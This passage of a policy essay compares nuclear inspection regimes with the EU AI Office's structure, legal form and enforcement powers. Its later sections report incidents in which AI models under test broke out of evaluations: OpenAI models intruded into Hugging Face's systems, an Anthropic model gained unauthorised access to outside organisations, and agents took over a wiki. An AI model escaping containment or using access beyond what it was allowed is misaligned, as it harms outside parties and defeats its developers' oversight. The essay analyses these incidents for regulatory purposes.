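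Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting in November 2026. By then inspectors had been unable to check Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although their guidelines call for monthly checks. They use satellite photographs as a partial substitute, but these cannot show what a lorry is carrying. In February the photographs showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

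The Agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but maintains that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Iran refuses to discuss monitoring under threat of attack. Its security concern is real, since a detailed inspection report could help an attacker choose targets. But it also has an obvious interest in keeping its adversaries uncertain about the uranium, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive matters.

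### Fifteen months to send a letter

The Board had a duty to report the June 2025 finding to the Security Council, but put this off at four further meetings to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the four Western governments' account in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against.

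Delay can be reasonable if it leaves room for diplomacy, but Iran gave inspectors less access as the months passed, though the second round of attacks makes it hard to blame this on the Board's delay. The previous referral, in 2006, led the Security Council to order Iran to halt certain nuclear work and, when Iran refused, to impose a series of sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), similar action is unlikely this time because Russia and China oppose the referral and can veto any measure. In 2026, relations among the Council's permanent members were a greater obstacle than the facts in the inspectors' reports.

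### Does the risk of detection deter?

Some of the evidence for deterrence comes from what governments did to avoid inspectors. Iraq spent money on a parallel fuel cycle even though it already had highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel. It planned to seize that fuel for a quick bomb only after invading Kuwait in August 1990, when it had much less to lose. Safeguards apparently led Iraq to take a slower and more expensive route to a bomb, but did not persuade it to give up.

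Iran may have responded more strongly. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that it had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny after its secret sites were exposed. But the United States had also just invaded neighbouring Iraq, and Iran's fear of being invaded next could explain the halt equally well.

Statistical studies try to go beyond single cases. Researchers typically record whether each state was pursuing nuclear weapons in each year and whether it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They then compare members with non-members, allowing for wealth, industrial capacity, alliances and dangerous neighbours. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke did this in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) and found that members were less likely to start a weapons programme, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation in the world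 as a whole.

The difficulty is that states choose whether to join. Imagine 100 states, of which 80 have no interest in a bomb and all join. Of the 20 that are interested, ten join and ten stay out. Suppose the treaty has no effect at all, and four in each group of ten start a programme. The results would be:

- members: 4 programmes among 90 states, or 4.4%
- non-members: 4 programmes among 10 states, or 40%

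Members would look nine times safer although the treaty had changed nobody's behaviour.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each state's willingness to join treaties from the other treaties it had ratified, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it depends on how well a state's record on other treaties indicates its interest in a bomb. A government could willingly sign conventions on trade or human rights and still want nuclear weapons.

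Both studies measured the effect of belonging to the treaty, which brings promises, access to technology and diplomatic pressure as well as inspections, so neither isolates the effect of inspection. The Additional Protocol is even harder to assess, because very few states have started weapons programmes since the Board approved it. The clearest suspect is Syria, which never accepted the protocol and whose secret reactor Israel bombed in 2007. With so few cases, one new programme in a state with the protocol could overturn the result. The states most willing to sign are also likely to be those with the least to hide. The treaty as a whole seems to restrain some governments, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much of this is due to inspectors.

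### Euratom inspects firms directly

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, has a stronger inspectorate than the IAEA, though it covers far fewer countries. Six states founded Euratom by treaty in 1957. It remains legally separate from the EU but shares its members and institutions, so Euratom's inspectors are European Commission officials.

The Community formally owns all the plutonium and enriched uranium in civil use on its territory. Firms that hold the material lawfully have an unlimited right to use it, so the Community's ownership changes little in daily business. But it means that a firm that breaks the rules cannot treat the material as its private property.

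| | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it deals with | The firms and laboratories that hold nuclear material | Governments, which answer for their firms |
| What it checks | That civil material goes to its declared use, in every member state including France | That non-nuclear states do not divert material to weapons |
| Access | At all times, to the places, data and people that deal with the material | On routine visits, to points agreed in advance, and to more places under the Additional Protocol |
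| If someone refuses entry | The President of the EU's Court of Justice rules within three days on whether to order it | The Board can demand access and report the state to the Security Council |
| Sanctions | A warning, loss of assistance, up to four months under outside administration, or withdrawal of nuclear material | Loss of assistance and suspension of membership rights |

In 1990 the Commission used the third of its sanctions against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in northern Germany. The company had mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States without declaring it. The Commission placed the company under administration for four months, the longest period the treaty allows. Advanced Nuclear Fuels sued, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993 (Case C-308/90), two years after the administration had ended. If the IAEA alone had found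 the error, it could only have raised it with the German government.

The Commission still needed Germany's help, because the treaty requires it to choose the administrator jointly with the state concerned. The Lingen case was also not politically difficult, because the company had made an error in handling its material and the German government had no reason to protect it.

Euratom has also missed much larger losses. In 1968 a ship left Antwerp for Italy with about 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, which never arrived and probably went to Israel. Euratom learned of the loss only after the ship had delivered its cargo elsewhere, and the public did not learn of it until 1977. Euratom's direct powers over firms were of little use once the uranium had left the Community. Those powers also do not cover military material, so its inspectors have no authority over France's weapons.

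### Two inspectorates in one plant

Euratom was already inspecting its members when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was under negotiation, and the members wanted its inspections to take the place of the IAEA's. The Soviet Union objected that the western Europeans would be inspecting themselves. In a compromise signed in 1973, Euratom agreed to keep the accounts of nuclear material and carry out its own inspections, while the IAEA would check enough to reach an independent conclusion.

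This often put two sets of inspectors in the same plant doing much the same work. In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". They now plan inspections together, share instruments and laboratory analysis, and try to send only one inspector for each job. Some duplication has to remain, because if the IAEA just copied Euratom's results, a government outside Europe would have no more reason to believe them than the Soviet Union had.

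### Did Euratom depend on trust?

Common inspection appealed to Euratom's founders partly because they lacked trust in one another. They signed the treaty only twelve years after the Second World War, and France in particular wanted assurance that West Germany would not build a bomb. This weakens the objection that Euratom's powers were easy to grant because its members already trusted one another. Argentina and Brazil were also long-standing rivals, with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes, when they set up a joint inspectorate in 1991 in which each country's experts inspect the other's plants.

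The objection is still partly right. The founders of Euratom were allies or close partners under American protection, and Argentina and Brazil spent several years improving relations before they let each other's inspectors in. Euratom has also never confronted a member government that was secretly building a bomb, so nobody knows whether its powers would work against one. Those powers depend on a court whose rulings national governments normally obey, and the United States, China and Russia have no such court in common.

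## Why is the EU's AI regulator not an agency?

The AI Office's staff work for the European Commission, as Euratom's inspectors do. The EU could have set up an agency for AI, as it did for medicines, but a Commission department could start work within weeks, and EU case law limits the decisions an agency can take on its own.

### The available forms

The EU can organise a regulator in four main ways.

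| Form | Example | How the EU creates it | Can it make policy choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission department | AI Office | The Commission reorganises its own staff | Yes, because the Commission itself takes the decisions |
| Agency | EMA | Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers) pass a regulation | Only within narrow limits |
| Treaty body | ECB | Member states write it into the EU treaties | Yes, within its treaty powers |
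| Network of national authorities | European Data Protection Board | Parliament and the Council pass a regulation | Mostly no: members enforce the law at home and coordinate with one another |

A body established by the EU treaties, such as the European Central Bank (ECB), has the most secure independence, since no ordinary law can abolish it. When governments wanted the ECB to supervise banks, they could use an existing treaty clause. The treaties have no such clause for AI, so an AI regulator with the ECB's status would require a treaty amendment ratified by all 27 member states.

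A network is much easier to create than an agency, but its members may enforce the same law very differently. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that in 2024 the German data protection authorities issued 416 fines, the Spanish 281 and the Italian 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. Population explains only part of this, since Spain has fewer people than Italy but issued twice as many fines.

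That left the Commission and an agency as the realistic candidates for supervising large AI models.

### The Meroni doctrine

The limits on agencies go back to a 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, charged steel firms a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Its executive, the High Authority, had two bodies set up under Belgian private law run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and the Court annulled the order to pay.

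The Court held that the High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", whose use judges could check against objective criteria. It could not give the two bodies so much discretion that they were in effect making economic policy. The Court saw the treaty's division of power among particular institutions as a protection for the firms they governed. The High Authority could veto the bodies' decisions, but the Court did not think this gave it enough control.

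*Romano* (1981) concerned the exchange rate for a migrant worker's pension. A committee of government representatives had decided which rate to use, and the Court ruled that such a committee could not adopt "acts having the force of law". For decades lawyers took the two judgments to mean that agencies could advise and carry out instructions, but not make binding rules.

Agencies gained influence anyway by issuing guidelines that are not legally binding but are hard to ignore. A firm or national authority that departs from them may have to explain why or be publicly named (Simoncini, 2025, *Eroding Meroni*). Aircraft makers, for example, treat the EU aviation safety agency's technical specifications as binding. An AI agency could gain similar influence by publishing the tests it expects developers to run.

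The Court relaxed the doctrine in 2014. After the financial crisis, EU legislators had allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an agency, to restrict or ban short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own in the hope that the price will fall. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA a political power. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), a press release, lists the conditions that persuaded the judges otherwise:

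- ESMA could act only against a threat to the markets or to financial stability that crossed borders.
- National authorities must have failed to act, or have acted inadequately.
- ESMA had to consult the EU's board for systemic financial risk and notify the national authorities concerned.
- It had to avoid creating regulatory arbitrage or doing disproportionate harm to the markets.
- It had to review each measure at least every three months.

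The Commission could also specify what counted as a threat. Because of these limits, the Court found ESMA's power precise enough for judges to review. It also rejected the objection based on *Romano*, because the treaties now expressly allow agencies to adopt general rules.

The next major case concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 the Board adopted a plan to sell Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, to its rival Santander for one euro. The Commission endorsed the plan the same day. When investors sued the Board, a lower EU court accepted the case, reasoning that the Board had made the technical assessment and the Commission had made the discretionary choices.

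In June 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union reversed this, holding that the discretionary and technical parts of such a plan were "inextricably linked". Only the Commission's endorsement had made the sale binding, so investors had to sue the Commission. The arrangement was lawful because the Commission could require changes to the plan as well as veto it. It had 24 hours to object to the discretionary parts, and if it did, the Board had eight hours to change them as instructed. The Council could also stop a rescue it did not consider to be in the public interest.

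An agency can still take some discretionary decisions by itself. In 2018 the Board declined to rescue ABLV, a Latvian bank that could no longer make payments in dollars after the United States accused it of money laundering. ABLV argued that the Board could not decide this alone. The Court rejected the argument in December 2025, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest* (2026) explains. To refuse a rescue, the Board only had to find that one legal condition was not met. It did not have to choose among ways of rescuing the bank, and its refusal imposed no measures and required no spending.

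### Is a dangerous model a technical finding?

No court has applied these cases to an AI agency. Suppose testers find that a new model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 3%. The model also helps hospitals diagnose patients, and hundreds of European companies have built products on it. Could an agency decide the risk is unacceptable and order the model off the market?

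This is arguably a technical finding. The legislators could make the policy choice in advance, for example by banning any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success, and the agency would only have to measure the increase. A court could check the measurement with experts' help. ESMA's bans on short selling also affect whole markets, and the judges accepted them because the law set the conditions. An agency could then probably decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class, since the law itself sets out the duties that follow.

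The opposite reading rests on the word "unacceptable". Testers can estimate the increase from 1% to 3%, but they cannot determine by testing how many better diagnoses would justify it. In the Banco Popular case, the Court described wide discretion as the freedom needed to reconcile objectives that sometimes conflict. Banning a leading model would mean weighing public safety against the interests of patients and companies, and perhaps against relations with the United States. Even the measurement involves judgement, because somebody has to decide who counts as a novice and which pathogens to test. Simoncini makes the same point about technical assessments in general, though she concludes that the Court should accept some discretion once the legislators have set the priorities.

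Under current case law, the second reading seems stronger for an order to withdraw a model. Precise criteria would make the decision easier to delegate, but in AI they go out of date quickly, as the 10^25 FLOP threshold did. Vaguer criteria would last longer but give the agency the kind of discretion that the Court refused to allow in *Meroni*.

The ABLV ruling also suggests that an agency would find it easier to clear a model than to ban one. Closing an investigation imposes nothing on the developer, so the Court might let an agency do it alone. But a mistaken clearance could do more harm than a mistaken ban, and the Meroni doctrine, which is meant to stop agencies from taking too much power, offers little protection against an agency's failure to act.

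The doctrine therefore does not rule out an AI agency. Such an agency could test and classify models and propose measures, while the Commission took the most contentious decisions, much as it already gives final approval to medicines the EMA has assessed.

### How the Commission got the job

The European Parliament had asked for an AI agency long before the EU had an AI law. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, cites its resolutions of 2017 and 2019, which called for a body to supply technical, legal and ethical expertise. The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 instead proposed a board of national authorities. Stix still thought an agency likely within ten years and described four roles for it:

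- a coordinator would help national authorities apply the Act in the same way;
- an analyser would collect data and point out problems, such as slow safety assessments;
- a developer would propose changes to the rules, such as new uses to classify as high-risk;
- an investigator would check whether companies and governments obeyed the rules.

Stix wanted the developer to be independent of the Commission, so that an outsider would examine what the Commission had overlooked. She also warned that institutions are hard to change once they exist, which made the initial choice especially important.

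In June 2023 Parliament adopted a negotiating position that included an "AI Office" as an independent EU body with its own legal personality. It would mainly have advised and coordinated, leaving most enforcement to national authorities. According to hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv, negotiators scaled the plan down and put the Office inside the Commission. But the final law gave the Commission far stronger powers over general-purpose models than Parliament had planned for the independent Office. *Recital 162* of the Act justifies giving the Commission these powers by the need to make the best use of expertise gathered at EU level.

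Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023. The Commission created the Office on 24 January 2024, before the Act had passed, citing the need to start preparing as soon as possible. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it in the directorate-general for digital policy, known as DG CONNECT, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. Its first officials came from existing staff, and its operating money came from an EU programme for digital technology. A footnote adds that, despite its name, the Office is not a "European Office", which is a category in the EU's financial rules.

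The Commission announced the Office's structure in May 2024. Kroet's *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* describes the Office as a reorganised version of a unit that already dealt with AI. Sioli, previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became its head. The Commission still had to recruit about 80 of the Office's planned 140 staff, but it had a working organisation before the Act entered into force that August. To set up an agency, the legislators would have had to agree on its powers, budget and seat, and the agency would then have had to hire a director and staff.

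### Should it become an agency now?

Researchers and officials have continued to question the arrangement since 2024. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) makes recommendations on the Office's institutional design, among other subjects, so that the Act is applied more consistently. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) calls the Office a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in its daily work but no legal independence. In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, Pavlidis asks whether the EU still needs a stronger supranational agency now that the Office exists.

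Others want a regulator for more than AI. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (September 2026) reported on calls for a single digital agency. Koomen and Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, count 315 bodies enforcing 171 EU digital laws. TikTok's recommendation system alone falls under four of these laws, each with different regulators. An agency for AI alone could add another body to the total unless it took over work from some of the existing ones.

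Zenner and Koomen object to the Commission mainly because it polices technology companies while seeking good relations with the governments of their home countries. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the largest AI developers are based. The Office must also promote the European AI industry. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the politician responsible for digital policy, has promised to keep enforcing EU rules and to pursue an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. She may well keep both promises, but if the Commission closes a case against an American developer during trade talks, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did so because the evidence was weak or to protect the talks.

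An agency would not necessarily be tougher. Governments usually have seats on an EU agency's management board, and some governments want to attract AI companies. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be independent, yet Zenner and Koomen report that the Irish authority, the lead regulator for most of the large American platforms, dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision. Political control also has a democratic advantage, because Parliament can question commissioners and force the whole Commission to resign.

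The Commission's main advantage over an agency is that it can already take binding decisions, including those that call for wide discretion. Moving the Office's staff into an agency while they are handling their first cases would cause delays, and developers could challenge the agency's early decisions under the Meroni doctrine. Enforcement is probably better left with the Commission for the next few years.

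In the longer run, the EU could borrow the arrangement it uses for failing banks. An independent agency would investigate a model and publish a proposed decision, and the Commission would have a short time to accept it or order changes. The Commission could still put trade first, but only by overruling a published finding. It would also need to give its own reasons. In the Banco Popular case, the lower court let the Commission rely largely on the reasons given by the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks. Simoncini cites the objection that this made it impossible to tell whether the Commission had used its own judgement or merely approved the Board's.

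## What can the EU AI Office do, and what has it done?

Until August 2026 the AI Office had to rely on the cooperation of the companies it supervised. When the hacking ability of Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, caused concern earlier that year, the EU could not demand access to it. Anthropic voluntarily offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

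### Six units and two advisers

The Office has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, and two do most of the enforcement. Regulation and Compliance handles the legal side of the AI Act, and AI Safety examines the most capable models. The other four cover research and robotics, innovation policy, AI for the public good, and health and life sciences. A lead scientific adviser helps test models, and another adviser covers international affairs.

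The Office also works with three outside groups. The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states. The Advisory Forum includes companies, academics and campaign groups. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts, and its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel has the most direct role in enforcement because it can prompt an investigation.

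### From an alert to a fine

The AI Act makes the Commission the only enforcer of its rules on general-purpose models. Articles 88 to 94 govern the Commission's investigations, and Article 101 governs its fines.

If the Scientific Panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or belongs in the systemic-risk class, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" explaining why. The Commission informs the AI Board and decides whether to investigate. The Office can also act on its own initiative or on a tip. 高 reports that the Office has opened three channels: one for complaints from the public, one for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The Lyon company that builds recruitment software on a Californian model could use the second channel if the laboratory failed to supply the technical documentation it needs.

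The Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Under Article 91, as published by Better Regulation, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request. In that dialogue, the provider can clear up misunderstandings and the Office can find out which documents exist. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

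After consulting the AI Board, the Office can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through an API (a connection through which other software uses the model) or by other technical means, including source code. These evaluations let the Office run tests beyond those the provider chose to run.

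The Commission can then require the provider to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised serious concern about one, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding and close the case. Withdrawal works best for a model that runs only on the provider's computers. If the provider has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), other people can keep using their copies.

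The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include breaking the rules on models, withholding information, giving misleading answers, refusing access and ignoring a required measure. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The provider can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

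The Commission does not have to take every step in order. For example, it can fine a company that ignores its questions without testing the company's model.

### The code of practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers only in general terms. Article 55, for example, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not specify which tests to run or how quickly to report. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to systemic-risk models.

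Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Those that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in another way. The Act's duties apply to both groups, so signing mainly affects how the Office checks a company.

The code already covers AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that providers of systemic-risk models must consider how autonomous a model is and how people may use it as an agent. The code also gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

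### Powers over AI systems

The AI omnibus gave the Commission a separate set of powers, in Articles 75a to 75d, over the AI systems that the Office supervises directly. These systems are mainly products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The powers resemble those the Commission has long used against cartels.

The Commission can ask for information by simple request or by decision, as it can in EU competition cases. In those cases, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Commission asks by decision, the company must answer, but it can challenge the decision in court.

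The Commission can also inspect an AI system remotely or on site. For models, it can get access to the model but has no right to enter the provider's premises. On-site inspection will probably be most useful against companies with offices or computers in the EU, because Commission officials cannot force entry to a building in California, where many of the leading developers are based.

The Commission might need both kinds of inspection to enforce a new ban. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as other systems if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Suppose users report that a company's chatbot, built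 on its own model, undresses people in photographs. Inspectors could test the chatbot remotely to see how often it does this. To judge the safeguards, they might also need to examine the company's filters and its records of misuse.

If the evidence points to a breach, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings, and the company can respond. The company may offer to add filters and act on reports of misuse, and the Commission can make that offer binding. If the company does not follow the Commission's orders, the Commission can impose a periodic penalty, which grows every day until the company complies. The Court of Justice can review these penalties as well.

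### What could a €20 billion company lose?

For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the rules on models is:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum periodic penalty under the rules on systems is 5% of average daily turnover:

5% × (€20 billion ÷ 365) = 5% × €54.8 million ≈ €2.7 million a day

The company would have to keep refusing to comply for about seven months before the daily penalties reached €600 million. The €15 million alternative matters only to providers with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any higher turnover is more than €15 million.

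A fine of €600 million is about eleven days' turnover, which a company might accept as the price of releasing a model before its competitors. Losing access to the European market could cost it more. If the company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, and all of those sales depended on one model, withdrawal would cost it about €11 million a day, and after 55 days the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine. But withdrawal would also cut off every European business that had built products on the model, so the Commission would probably hesitate to order it unless the danger were serious.

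### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers over models on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. This date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, also says that the Commission used its powers that week. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives a later date, 29 August, for Virkkunen's confirmation of the requests. That was the date of her LinkedIn post about them, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) also places on that weekend.

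A Commission spokesman confirmed to the news service MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name them. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but none of the three immediately answered when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them for months.

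Most of the companies had to answer questions about copyright. The Commission wrote to those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. According to Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
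- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These requests were a preliminary step, not a formal investigation. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company if it ignores that one too.

In October the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

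By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Uuk reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new models were becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these questions were in addition to those sent in October.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine.

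### Does the Act cover a model that escapes?

The Hugging Face case tests the limits of the AI Act because the models broke in during an internal OpenAI evaluation of their hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. They spent about four days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes many running copies of the models sharing ways to break in, rather than a single rogue agent.

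The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models at that stage. It defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. Huxiu explains that, under these provisions together, a company that keeps a model in its laboratory may not legally be the model's provider, and so may have no duty under the Act to test the model, secure it or report what it does.

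Product-safety law has traditionally let regulators wait until a product goes on sale, because a prototype toaster still in the factory cannot start a fire in a customer's kitchen. But an AI model can harm outsiders as soon as it gets onto the internet, even if nobody has bought it. The exemption makes it doubtful that the Commission can evaluate a model that its developer has never put on the European market, although Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before their release.

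The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test and attacks real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI had not planned such a trial, so the definition fits the break-in poorly, even though it did real damage.

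The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes. The exemption for testing before release does not obviously cover further tests of a released model. But OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible, so its lawyers could argue in a formal case that GPT-5.6 Sol played only a minor part.

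Bloomberg's sources suggested another approach, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to consider risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. But that duty applies only to models that the Act covers. Legal experts questioned the approach in October, because both companies' incidents had happened during testing.

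Commentators also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Küsters thinks it probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules because of the exemption. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that OpenAI had to report it, but that companies may not have to report future incidents (Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Their view is more persuasive in this case because a released model was involved. If only unreleased models had escaped, the Commission's position would have been much weaker.

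The duties of model providers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the break-in became public. The Commission can ask about the break-in now, but a company fined for its conduct in July could object that the penalty did not yet apply. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission found that the company's precautions were still inadequate after 2 August.

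### How the Office learned of the break-in

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed the police. The company did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

On 31 July a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public. Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had found out from a company's blog post therefore seems wrong about the Office, though members of the European Parliament may well have learned of the break-in that way, as the public did.

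Benifei still had a point, because the Office had relied on OpenAI to report the break-in rather than discovering it itself. OpenAI had good reason to report it once Hugging Face had called in the police. A company whose model attacked someone less likely to notice would have less reason to tell the Office.

Two later incidents show how uncertain the duty to report remains. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, although nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. But in September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act requires providers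 to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. If companies decide this for themselves, the Office will receive reports that are hard to compare and may miss some incidents.

### The critics and the Commission's reply

Before the Office had sent its first requests, Benifei called on it to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, was still dissatisfied in the autumn. He belongs to the same party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, so his criticism was awkward for her. According to Uuk, Voss thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-changing technology and said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

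The Commission insists the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks or face large fines or even bans, AFP reported in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (Digital Journal, 2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the Office had started enforcing the rules and pointed to its questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

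She answered the charge that the Office was doing nothing, but not the doubt about whether the Act covers unreleased models. The Commission has a reasonable defence of its speed. It sent its first requests three weeks after gaining the power to do so, and if it rushed its first case and lost in court, developers would have less reason to take the next one seriously. The delay since then is harder for outsiders to judge, because neither the Commission's questions nor the companies' answers are public.

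Some campaigners want the Commission to make fuller use of its existing powers. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to develop the ability to check companies' claims about their computing power and test results. So far, the Office has mostly received companies' own accounts of their safety practices in reply to its questions. It could test some of those accounts by using its power to evaluate models.

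Others think the law itself has to change. One option is to narrow the research exemption so that developers have to contain and monitor powerful models before release. Some American states have moved in this direction. According to Huxiu, an Illinois law explicitly covers model development, though the main disclosure duties in such state laws still begin when a company deploys a model. A narrower exemption would burden harmless research unless legislators applied the new duties only to the most capable models.

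Another option is liability, which would let victims claim compensation from the developer. The Commission has withdrawn its proposal for an AI liability directive, and Benifei discusses the gaps this left in an interview with Jahangir, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Voss complains that the Commission has neglected the subject. A liability law could apply whenever a model caused damage, whether or not its developer had released it, so it could avoid the argument about when a model reaches the market. But it would help only after the damage, and victims would still have to find out whose model was responsible, which Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI came forward.

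## Which AI cases go to Brussels and which to national authorities?

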